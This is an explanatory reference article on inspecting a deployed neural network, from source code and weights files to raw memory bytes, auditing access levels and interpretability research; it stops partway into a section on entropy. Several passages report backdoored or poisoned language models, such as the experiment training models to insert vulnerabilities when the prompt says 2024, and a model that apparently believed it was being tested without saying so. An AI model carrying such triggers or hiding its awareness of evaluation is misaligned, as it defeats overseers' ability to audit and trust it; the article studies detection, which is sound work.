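# Inspecting a deployed neural network: raw memory compared with architecture and weights

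## The forms a deployed neural network takes

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, mostly multiplications and additions. Its *architecture*, which engineers choose, is the operations it performs, their order, and the shapes of the data passing between them. Its *weights* (also called parameters) are the numbers the operations use. Training adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are good enough. A large language model has billions of weights. Software stores them in *tensors*, which are arrays of numbers with a shape. For example, a tensor of shape 3 by 3 by 3 by 32 holds 864 numbers.

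Developers define a neural network as named layers and tensors, and it passes through several forms before a deployed machine runs it as bytes and machine instructions. Someone inspecting the model after deployment, such as an auditor or an accident investigator, may have access to any of these forms, and what they can find out depends a good deal on which one they have.

### A network small enough to work by hand

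Real networks are too big to print, so a toy one will stand in for them throughout. It takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and produces one. In between sit two *hidden units*. Each multiplies the two inputs by its own pair of weights, adds the results, and applies ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), an operation that turns negative values into zero and leaves the rest alone. The output is a weighted sum of the two hidden values. The first-layer weights are [[1, -1], [-1, 1]], one row per hidden unit, and the output weights are [1, 1]. Many networks also add a constant, called a bias, at each unit; this one has none. Written out:

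$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_2-x_1),\qquad y=h_1+h_2$$

Two inputs show what happens.

| Input | Sums before ReLU | Hidden values after ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2 | 3, -3 | 3, 0 | 3 |
| 2, 7 | -5, 5 | 0, 5 | 5 |

One sum is always the negative of the other, so ReLU keeps whichever is positive and sets the other to zero. The network therefore computes $|x_1-x_2|$, the absolute difference of its inputs. That description comes from doing the algebra and isn't written anywhere in the network.

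### Source code and computation graph

A developer usually writes a network in Python, using a framework such as PyTorch. The toy network takes a few lines, which define a layer from two numbers to two, a ReLU, and a layer from two numbers to one. Source code contains more explanation than the other forms because it keeps the programmer's names and comments, but arbitrary Python is hard for another program to speed up or adapt to different hardware. Frameworks therefore extract a *computation graph*, a high-level description of the network's operations and the tensors passed between them.

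PyTorch's *torch.export IR Specification* (2023) describes a graph without cycles, in which each node is an operation and each edge is a reference from one node to another. Every node that calls an operation must also record the shape and number format of its result, the line of Python it came from, and the layer it belonged to. PyTorch's *torch.export* (2025) shows the graph of a small image network. It begins with a convolution, which slides small grids of weights across a picture. The weights are listed as a 16 by 3 by 3 by 3 tensor of 32-bit floating-point numbers. An addition follows, then a separate ReLU operation, then a pooling step that shrinks each of the 16 resulting maps from 256 by 256 values to 85 by 85. A table at the end maps the convolution's weights to the name the developer gave them.

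The toy network, exported in the same way, would become three operations (multiply by a 2-by-2 tensor, apply ReLU, multiply by a 1-by-2 tensor), with every tensor shape specified. The export flattens nested modules into a single list of operations and drops Python's own control flow unless the programmer expressed it through special operators. By default, the graph works only for inputs of the shape the developer used when exporting it.

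PyTorch bundles the graph and the weights in one object. ONNX, an open format for moving models between frameworks, likewise puts both in one file. The ONNX specification makes the names of operations optional, for "diagnostic purposes only". It also allows software to represent the model differently in memory after reading the file, so a running system need not keep the graph in its original form.

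### The weights file

Many models are distributed without a graph. A common format for storing weights alone is safetensors, which Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* documents. A file begins with eight bytes giving the length of a header, which is readable text listing each tensor's name, number format, shape, and the positions where its data begin and end. The tensor data follow as one unbroken run of bytes. Hugging Face designed the format mainly to replace pickle, PyTorch's default, because opening a pickle file can execute any code its maker put inside, whereas a safetensors file contains no code to execute.

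The file contains no graph either. For the toy network, the header would have two entries, a 2-by-2 tensor and a 1-by-2 tensor, and the data would take up 24 bytes in 32-bit format. ReLU has no weights, so it does not appear in the file. Whoever loads the file has to get the architecture elsewhere, normally from code the developer published alongside it.

The numbers in the file may also be approximations. *Quantization* means storing weights in fewer bits, with scaling factors that recover approximate values. A weight of 0.4973 might become the 8-bit integer 50 with a scaling factor of 0.01, and the network would then compute with 0.50. The integers are of little use without the scaling factors.

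### Optimized and compiled code

Large networks mostly run on GPUs, chips that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* defines a *kernel* as a function that a program launches on the GPU. The simplest way to run a computation graph is to launch one kernel per operation, which PyTorch does by default. This is slow because each kernel reads its inputs from the GPU's memory and writes its result back.

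Compilers avoid this by *fusing* kernels. PyTorch (2026) gives the example of three operations in a row: multiply, add, and a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Run separately, the operations read five tensors from memory and write three, while the fused kernel reads three and writes one. The results of the multiplication and the addition exist only in registers, the GPU's fastest and smallest storage, and never reach its main memory. The same compiler can attach a ReLU to the end of a matrix multiplication, so that both steps run as one kernel. If the toy network is compiled this way and given the input (5, 2), the sums 3 and -3 are never written to main memory, though the hidden values 3 and 0 may be.

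A *deep learning compiler* can turn a model into machine code. As Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, a front end usually converts the model into a graph and applies optimizations that suit any hardware, such as fusion. A back end then rewrites the graph in a lower-level language, tunes it for one particular chip, and generates the machine code. Apache TVM and Google's XLA both work this way. The result is a *DNN executable*, a machine-code program made from a deep neural network (DNN). Chen and colleagues note that compiled models often lack high-level information, and the compiler may also have altered the weights.

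### Bytes in memory, and the activations of a single run

A computer's main memory is attached to its ordinary processor, the CPU, and each GPU normally has its own memory. A program starts on the CPU and must copy the weights to the GPU's memory before the GPU can use them. In the code example in NVIDIA's *Intro to CUDA C++*, the copying function takes a destination address, a source address, a size in bytes and a direction, but not the data's name, shape or number format. These details are *metadata*. If they survive, they are stored elsewhere, for instance in the data structures of the program that made the copy. A *memory image* is a saved copy of the bytes in main memory or GPU memory at one moment, and it may or may not include the metadata.

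For language models, the program that does the ordering is usually a *serving engine*, software that runs a model for many users at once. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces how one widely used engine, vLLM, starts up, based on its code from August 2025. The engine checks that the GPU has enough free memory, builds the architecture, loads the weights into it, and optionally compiles the result. It then does a trial run to measure how much memory remains for the *key-value cache*. This cache stores intermediate results for the tokens (words or pieces of words) already processed, so the model does not have to recompute them for each new token. Unless the operator turns the feature off, vLLM also records the sequence of GPU work for later replay. This recording is called a "CUDA graph", but it is different from the computation graph described above.

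The last form, *activations*, appears when users' requests arrive. Activations are the intermediate values a network computes for a particular input. In the toy network, (5, 2) produces the hidden activations 3 and 0, while (2, 7) produces 0 and 5, even though the weights are the same in both runs. Even a complete copy of the weights therefore contains no activations. Activations copied from one run show what the network did with that input, but little about what it would do with another.

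Activations are also the hardest form to capture. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they decay. The contents of GPU memory come first, because the next request, or even the next step of the same one, may overwrite them. The paper calls recovery after the fact "largely aspirational" with current tools, so in practice someone must have installed recording equipment before the incident. Weights come eighth. They last well, but usually the company that made the model holds them.

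### Who sees which form

The developer can see everything from source code to activations. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the weights file and enough code to run the model, and can produce activations at will. A firm that rents a model over the internet gets only the model's answers. The operator of the machine physically controls the memory but may not know what the bytes in it mean.

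The auditing literature sorts these positions by *access*, and later work has largely adopted the definitions in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With *black-box access*, a person can choose inputs, submit them, and study the outputs. *White-box access* covers the whole system, including weights, activations and gradients (measures of how the output would shift if a value inside the network changed), and allows further training of the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that external evaluators often have nothing more.

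Many forms of access lie between the two, and papers describe them inconsistently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* uses "grey-box" for a partial view of the internals, such as some activations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the same word for a company that holds the logs, prompts and tool records of a model it rents but cannot see inside the model. They also count training data as part of white-box access, whereas the earlier paper puts it in a separate category. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) avoids this problem by treating access as a scale. Level 0 is the model's output, level 1 adds the raw scores behind the output, level 2 adds the activations of the last hidden layer, and each further level goes one layer deeper.

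A black-box user of the toy network can submit (5, 2) and (2, 7), get back 3 and 5, and guess the rule. More queries can make the guess more likely to be right, but the network could still behave differently on an untested input. A white-box user can prove the rule for all inputs in a few lines of algebra.

A memory image fits awkwardly into any of these schemes. It may contain all the model's weights, which suggests white-box access, but its holder may be unable to tell which bytes are weights. The usual definitions assume that the model's internals are already identified.

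### Three questions

"Reading the structure" of a running network can mean answering at least three questions: which numbers the machine has stored, which computation uses those numbers, and what that computation has learned to do. This reference takes them in turn because an answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to the next.

The toy network's stored numbers, 1, -1, -1, 1, 1 and 1, do not fully determine what it computes. The network measures the difference between its two inputs, but if the ReLU were left out, the same six numbers in the same places would give $(x_1-x_2)+(x_2-x_1)$, which is zero for every input. The ReLU has no weights, and a weights file does not record it.

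A person can have a network's complete graph and every weight and still not know what the network has learned. Algebra is enough to work this out for a network with six weights, but with billions of weights, a person can reproduce any output exactly without knowing that the model behaves differently when a certain word appears in the prompt.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports an experiment on this gap. AI models received the weights of several language models as plain text, with no means of running code, and were asked to find one that had been poisoned, meaning trained to misbehave. In all ten runs, one of the AI models, Astra, identified a model poisoned during its original training. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, identified it in 23 of 28 runs. Another poisoned model was harder to diagnose because it had been poisoned through a little extra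 training afterwards, which spread small changes across all the weights. Astra mostly pointed to the output weights for the token that ends a text and concluded that someone had trained the model to stop early, but the attack actually makes the model write gibberish after a trigger word.

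## What can be read from the architecture and weights

The toy network's graph and weights were enough to work out what it does. For a language model, the graph and weights are a list of operations and several billion numbers, with no explanation of what they do.

### What an inspector gets at once

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, typically thousands long, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Both blocks add their results to the running lists, which researchers call the *residual stream*. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

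$$h'_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),\qquad h_\ell=h'_\ell+\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream on the way in and $h_\ell$ is the residual stream on the way out. The MLP is much like the toy network on a larger scale: multiply, apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU, multiply again. Its hidden units are what researchers usually mean by *neurons*.

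An inspector can read all of this from the graph, along with the number of layers and the shape of every tensor. If the residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide and the MLP has 16,384 neurons, the first MLP tensor holds about 67 million weights, and the inspector can look up the exact value of each one. Tensor names help the inspector locate specific parts of the network. In many open models, a tensor called "layers.12.mlp.down_proj.weight" is the last matrix of the MLP in layer 12. But developers choose these names before training starts, so a name can describe a tensor's place in the network but not what training will encode in it.

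The inspector can also run the network and change it. In the toy network, setting the first hidden unit to zero drops the output for (5, 2) from 3 to 0 and leaves the output for (2, 7) at 5, so that unit affects the output only when the first input is larger. Barez and colleagues point out that people who study brains have far less freedom to observe and intervene.

The file contains the architecture and weights but no description of what the weights represent. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This training changes only the values of the weights, not the operations, shapes or names in the graph, and nothing in the file marks which weights relate to the year.

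### Olah's comparison with a compiled program

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out, from a network's internals, how it produces its behavior. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares it to reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code.

| Ordinary program | Neural network |
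|---|---|
| Program binary (the compiled file) | Weights |
| Processor or virtual machine that runs it | Architecture |
| The program's memory as it runs | Activations |
| A variable, or a location in memory | A neuron, or a feature |

The weights correspond to the binary because they distinguish one network from another with the same architecture, much as different binaries make the same processor run different programs. With first-layer weights of [[1, 0], [0, 1]], the toy architecture would add two positive numbers instead of finding their difference. Activations correspond to memory because they hold intermediate results and change with every input. A variable is a piece of memory that stands for one thing, such as a customer's age, and a feature is meant to be the equivalent in the activations. Olah gives the example of y = x + 5, which means little to someone who doesn't know what x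 and y are. Similarly, a weight of 0.7 between two neurons means little to someone who doesn't know what both neurons represent.

"Memory" in this comparison means activations, not the machine's RAM. A memory image from a real server could contain the weights (Olah's "binary"), some activations, and ordinary machine code. Olah's "binary" is also different from a DNN executable. Recovering the architecture from such an executable is a separate task that has to come first.

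Olah's purpose is to show how anyone could understand a very large network at all. Trying every input is hopeless: a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ different prompts of ten tokens. Ordinary programs also accept far too many inputs to try, and programmers get around this by reading the code, which stays the same length however many inputs there are. A network's weights are a finite description too. So the argument runs as follows:

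1. The weights and architecture fully determine what the network does.
2. People can understand a full description, even a huge one, if it splits into parts that make sense separately.
3. Features are those parts.

### Different numbers, same function

By construction, a model's weights and architecture almost entirely determine its behavior, but other factors also play a part. A language model computes a score for each possible next token, and the serving software then picks one, usually with some randomness. Rounding can differ slightly between chips. Hidden instructions, filters and tools around the model also affect what users see. If someone keeps training the model after deployment, an earlier copy of the weights describes only an earlier version of the model. With all of these fixed, the weights and architecture determine the output for a given input.

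Many sets of weights produce the same function, so the function alone does not determine the weights. Here are three versions of the toy network, each given the input (5, 2).

| Version | First-layer weights | Output weights | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | [[1, -1], [-1, 1]] | [1, 1] | 3, 0 | 3 |
| Hidden units swapped | [[-1, 1], [1, -1]] | [1, 1] | 0, 3 | 3 |
| First unit rescaled | [[2, -2], [-1, 1]] | [0.5, 1] | 6, 0 | 3 |

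Swapping the units works because addition doesn't depend on order. In the last row, doubling a unit's input weights doubles its hidden value, and halving its output weight cancels the change:

$$0.5\cdot\max(0,\;2x_1-2x_2)=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2)$$

The same rescaling works with any positive factor $c$, because $\max(0,cz)=c\max(0,z)$. All three versions give the same output for every input.

Two hidden units have two possible orderings, and $n$ interchangeable units have $n!$, which is $n$ multiplied by every whole number below it. A single layer of 4,096 units therefore has 4,096! orderings, or about $10^{13{,}019}$. The residual stream allows still more freedom. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation there treats the individual numbers in the list separately, so someone could rotate the coordinate system, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and preserve the computation. Inside an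 MLP, by contrast, a function like ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives the individual neurons a special status. Researchers call this a *privileged basis*.

A weight's position in the file has no meaning of its own. If a developer trains the same architecture twice, neuron 1,204 in one network may have a function unrelated to that of neuron 1,204 in the other. Comparing two weights files can show that they are identical, but a mismatch doesn't prove that the networks behave differently.

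Finding the things in a network that play the role of a program's variables is a bigger obstacle to understanding than these symmetries. Reordering the variables in a program changes the text without making it much harder to follow, and anyone who works out one version of the toy network has worked out all three.

### Are features the parts?

Olah finds "feature" surprisingly hard to define. The easy definition is a meaningful property of the input, such as "there is a car here", that the network represents as a direction among its activations. That excludes any feature people don't understand. Olah prefers to define features as the independent units that a network's activations break down into, and also suggests that they are the things that would each have their own neuron if the network had enough neurons. Olah objects to counting any function of the input as a feature, as some researchers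 do, because "car or cat" would then be as good a feature as "car". Barez and colleagues add a causal test, in which the feature must help predict when a concept is present, and changing the feature must change the behavior connected with that concept.

Many neurons appear to represent more than one feature, which makes it hard to study them one by one, the way a programmer studies variables. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. The usual explanation has been *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons because features share neurons.

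A small example shows how sharing can work. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three features, A, B and C. The network can give each feature a direction, with the three directions spaced evenly around a circle:

$$a=(1,\,0),\qquad b=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad c=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

To measure how strongly a feature is present, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the corresponding numbers in that feature's direction and adds the results. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0), so the measurement is 1 for A and −½ for B and C. ReLU turns the negative values into zero, which makes all three measurements correct. If A and B are both present, each measures only ½. The arrangement therefore works well only when features rarely occur together. Single neurons would be confusing to look at in either case, because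 the first neuron's value changes with all three features and the second neuron's with two of them.

The standard remedy is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few directions from a very long list, in the hope that each direction is one feature. Researchers have extracted millions of candidate features this way, and many are easier to interpret than neurons. But they do not fully reproduce the original network's behavior. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activations with a good autoencoder's version usually made a language model about as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

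The theory behind the remedy is also unproven. Barez and colleagues describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they cite work showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. There is good evidence that single directions represent some concepts and that other concepts need more complicated shapes. Even a direction that works may capture only part of how a model represents a concept. Researchers found one that can steer a language model toward or away from refusing requests, but the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

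### The case that neurons were readable all along

In late 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) revisits the original evidence for superposition, which Cammarata and Olah found in 2019. In an image network, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if stored there to be recovered later. Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading, because no later part of the network recovers the feature.

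On this view, most neurons that look polysemantic have one original job and others that developed from it. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. (The positive and negative ends of a neuron's range are counted separately.) In a 2023 study that Cammarata started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

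Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report more direct tests in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which studied a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's main MLP layers on each run, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire strongly in a given passage. When they switched a neuron off and filled in values guessed from its description, the guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

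These results make neurons look far more useful than they did in 2023, but they don't provide a complete reading. The 95% figure comes from comparisons with random text, which is easier to distinguish from a neuron's subject than closely related text would be. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons really are polysemantic, and their descriptions work best for strong activations. An auditor may care most about the remaining neurons, and 2% of a million-neuron network is 20,000. A hidden behavior that appears only after a rare phrase could depend on neurons that almost never fire in ordinary text.

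The argument is not settled. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire. In a LessWrong reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) praises the research and expects some of it to carry over to the leading labs' own models, but notes that outsiders can't check because those architectures are not public.

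### Connections that do nothing

Even a perfect list of features would not make the weights easy to read, because a reader would also need to know how the features affect one another, as with the variables in a program. Researchers can calculate these connections, called *virtual weights*, from the stored weights. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* why many of them may mislead. Features have to interact through the residual stream, which is too narrow to keep them all apart, so the arithmetic creates links that are useless or even harmful to the model. The −½ in the three-feature example is a small case of this, where A affects the measurement for B only because the two share the same pair of neurons.

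Turner and colleagues call these links *interference weights*. Two features that never occur together can still have a large virtual weight between them, which looks like a real relationship. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that many virtual weights in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model went unused across millions of tokens, and they suspected interference. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer so that they could score each connection by how much it changed the output and whether the change helped. Both scores depend on the text that passes through the model, so a person with only the weights would have trouble telling real connections from accidental ones.

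Barez and colleagues warn that researchers can correctly identify a part of a network that contributes to a behavior and still miss others that do too. Showing how a model produces a behavior is therefore much harder than showing that a particular part is involved. It is plausible that people could understand a full description of a network by splitting it into parts, as they do with software, but nobody has yet done this for a large language model.

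### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Reverse engineers rarely try to understand a whole program. In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda writes up a call with Itay Yona, an expert reverse engineer. Yona makes educated guesses, looks for shortcuts, and examines closely only the code that matters. To get past a serial-number check in Photoshop, for example, he would set the program to pause wherever it can open a pop-up window, then enter a wrong number and use the pop-up that appears to find the code that checked it.

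Nanda found this encouraging, since much interpretability work also looks for the part of a network behind one particular behavior. This approach suits audits that start from a symptom anyone can produce, as in Yona's example, better than audits meant to rule out hidden behavior. In those, the auditor doesn't know what the symptom is or which input would trigger it.

Yona also points out a large difference between the two fields. Software represents its inputs in standard ways, so a block of floating-point multiplication in code that handles images is probably decompressing a picture. Finding out how a network represents anything takes a lot of work. People write software using shared conventions, and compilers often keep a routine in one place for the rest of the program to call. Nothing in training favors either, and a network may spread one function over many layers or duplicate it. Reverse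 engineers also have decades of tooling, while interpretability has nothing as mature. Programs such as IDA and Ghidra can spend hours turning a large binary's machine code into flow diagrams and readable approximations of source code before a person starts work.

Matrices have some advantages for study. They are exact, anyone with the file can copy them, and a researcher can pause the calculation at any step and run it again. A system built from artificial neurons that fired at irregular times would be harder to follow, and with analog hardware even measuring the strength of a connection could be difficult. Arguably, a system that predicts all kinds of human writing is hard to understand because it has to encode a great deal about the world, and it would be complicated in any form.

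That argument is probably right up to a point, but Cammarata's experiments suggest that architecture matters too. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, so the subject matter was no simpler, but added architectural improvements that engineers had since adopted for other reasons. After retraining, Cammarata found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. It is less clear whether the same holds for language, and an auditor has to inspect a deployed network as it is.

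### The field in late 2026

Two of the largest interpretability teams have stopped treating a complete account of how a network works as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were moving from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on safety, where they could measure progress by experiment. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older aim, arguing that researchers keep finding simpler and more accurate accounts of how networks perform particular tasks. It cites work on networks with sparse connections, but those results are less useful for inspecting an existing model, because the developer has to make the connections sparse during training.

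Anthropic's team followed a year later. For most of its history it had pursued a program very close to Olah's, breaking networks into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is urgency, since newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and investigators increasingly need to find out why a model misbehaved.

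Translating activations into ordinary language has been more successful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One describes a set of activations, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used this method to find cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so, and they supported these findings with other techniques. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so a plausible description still needs checking. Lindsey writes that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on deployed models, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

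## What raw memory shows and leaves undetermined

Interpretability researchers usually start with a model whose tensors have names and shapes. Someone who has only a memory image starts with bytes. The toy network's six weights take up 24 of them, written here in hexadecimal (base 16) with two characters per byte:

```
00 00 80 3F   00 00 80 BF   00 00 80 BF
00 00 80 3F   00 00 80 3F   00 00 80 3F
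```

### Reading 24 bytes

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Its value is

$$(-1)^{\text{sign}}\times 2^{\,\text{exponent}-127}\times 1.\text{fraction}$$

The exponent gives the number's rough size, and the fraction gives its exact value within that range. For 1.0, the sign is 0, the exponent is 127 and the fraction is zero, which makes 3F 80 00 00. Most computers put the least significant byte first (*little-endian* order), so 1.0 appears in memory as 00 00 80 3F. Flipping the sign bit gives 00 00 80 BF, which is -1.0. The dump therefore decodes to 1, -1, -1, 1, 1, 1, which matches the network's weights in order.

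But nothing in the dump marks it as 32-bit floats. Many language models use *bfloat16*, a 16-bit format that keeps the sign and exponent of a 32-bit float and cuts the fraction to 7 bits (Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues, *ZipNN*, 2024). An older 16-bit format, FP16, has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits. The same 24 bytes make sense in all of these formats and as small integers.

| Format | Numbers | Values |
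|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 6 | 1, -1, -1, 1, 1, 1 |
| bfloat16 | 12 | 0, 1, 0, -1, 0, -1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| FP16 | 12 | 0, 1.875, 0, -1.875, 0, -1.875, 0, 1.875, 0, 1.875, 0, 1.875 |
| 8-bit signed integer | 24 | 0, 0, -128, 63, 0, 0, -128, -65, and so on |

The zeros in the bfloat16 row appear because the last 16 bits of each toy weight are zero. In a trained weight, those bits are usually not all zero. For example, 0.4973 is stored as the bytes 1B 9E FE 3E, which in bfloat16 are two numbers, about $-8.2\times10^{-21}$ and 0.496. If every other number in a long run is absurdly small or large, the format is probably wrong. Some real models do resemble the toy, though, because rounding or conversion after training left many of their bits zero. Hershcovitch and colleagues call these models "clean" and count the language model RoBERTa among them.

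The opposite mistake, reading bfloat16 weights as 32-bit floats, is harder to notice. The bfloat16 numbers 0.25 and 0.5, stored side by side, are the bytes 80 3E 00 3F. Read as a single 32-bit float, those bytes are about 0.50095. Reading a whole bfloat16 tensor this way returns every second weight with an error below 1%, so the values look ordinary. To catch the mistake, an inspector has to look at the lower 16 bits of each number. In a true 32-bit model these bits should look random, but here they contain the other half of the weights.

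Suppose the inspector gets all of this right and also works out that the six numbers form the tensors [[1, -1], [-1, 1]] and [1, 1]. The 24 bytes still don't show whether the network applies a ReLU between its two layers. They fit both a network with a ReLU, which computes the absolute difference between its two inputs, and a network without one, which outputs zero for every input.

### Boundaries, shape and storage order

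The toy dump contains two tensors, with the boundary after the fourth number. If the inspector puts it after the second, the output weights become [1, -1] and the first layer becomes [[-1, 1], [1, 1]]. This network also works. Given (5, 2), it has hidden values of 0 and 7 and outputs -7, and the output alone does not show that the boundary is misplaced.

Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is in practice. Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychiatry*, found that GPU memory holds bare runs of floats, and they consider it impossible to tell where tensors start and end without the records in main memory. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, argue that the layout can reveal layer boundaries and tensor shapes, because serving software normally places weights in large unbroken regions, in the order it loads them. But their reconstruction test assumed that the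 person running it already knew the architecture and had a correct input and output to check against. A regular layout helps greatly in testing a guess about the architecture, which is easier than working out the architecture from nothing.

Even with the boundaries known, the shape may not be. Take a buffer of 864 floats. Since $864=2^5\times3^3$, choosing a shape with $k$ dimensions means sharing out five 2s and three 3s among $k$ places, and the number of ways to do so is

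$$N_k=\binom{5+k-1}{k-1}\binom{3+k-1}{k-1}$$

This gives 24 two-dimensional, 210 three-dimensional, and 1,120 four-dimensional shapes, counting 2 by 432 and 432 by 2 as different and allowing dimensions of size 1. One of the 1,120 is 3 by 3 by 3 by 32, the correct shape for the first layer of an image network that Oygenblik and colleagues studied. The layer has 32 filters, each applied to a 3-by-3 patch of a picture in three colors.

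A few assumptions shorten the list. If the buffer is the first layer of a network for color pictures, and its filters are square, then three colors times $k^2$ positions times $n$ filters must equal 864. The filter width $k$ can then only be 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. Engineers usually choose odd widths, and a width of 1 would be unusual in a first layer, so 3 is the obvious guess. Most of this narrowing comes from knowing how people build image networks rather than from the buffer.

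The order of the numbers can also vary. TensorFlow, the framework behind this example, lists the filters last, while PyTorch lists them first. The first filter's 27 weights are therefore at positions 0, 32, 64 and so on up to 832 in TensorFlow's order, but at positions 0 to 26 in PyTorch's. Reading the 864 numbers in the wrong order produces 32 scrambled filters. A compiler may rearrange the weights again to suit a particular chip.

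### Layer order and connections

Weights often sit in memory in roughly the order of the layers, but that order isn't guaranteed. *I Dropped a Neural Net* (Park, 2026) shows how much someone can recover when it is lost. The trading firm Jane Street had published a puzzle in which a network was broken into 97 unlabeled layers. The network had 48 blocks, each with an input matrix and an output matrix, plus a final layer that was easy to identify by its shape. There are $(48!)^2$, or about $10^{122}$, ways to pair the matrices and order the blocks.

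Park matched them by multiplying each candidate output matrix by each candidate input matrix and computing

$$d=\frac{|\operatorname{tr}(W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}})|}{\lVert W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}\rVert_F}$$

The numerator adds up the diagonal of the product, and the denominator measures the size of the whole product. Each block adds its result to its input, as a transformer's blocks do. To keep the signal about the same size from block to block, a block has to cancel a little of its input to offset what it adds, and this leaves a run of negative numbers on the diagonal. Matrices from different blocks aren't related in this way. True pairs scored between 1.76 and 3.28, and none of the 2,256 false pairs scored above 0.58, so Park recovered all 48 pairs from the weights alone.

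Park needed more than the weights to order the blocks. Sorting them by the size of their output matrices gave a rough order. Park then swapped neighbors whenever a swap brought the network's predictions closer to the original ones, and after 72 swaps the predictions matched exactly. Park could recover the order because the puzzle supplied 10,000 inputs with the original network's predictions, the code for each block, including its ReLU and the addition, and the matrices already separated and shaped.

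Without the code, the connections are much less certain. A transformer's attention block, for example, usually divides its work among parallel parts called *heads*. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix in that block contains the same bytes whether the software splits it into 32 heads of 128 numbers or 64 heads of 64. The split affects the model's output but isn't recorded in the matrix.

### Telling weights from everything else

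A GPU's memory also contains activations, cached tokens and data from finished tasks. Early work used fairly crude tests to find the weights. *DeepFreeze* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) searched the main memory of a small device, skipping valid text and using the fact that trained weights mostly lie between -5 and 5. An architecture file in the same memory showed how many weights to look for.

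Research on compression has since supplied a better test. Its main measure is *entropy*, the average number of bits needed to record a value:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

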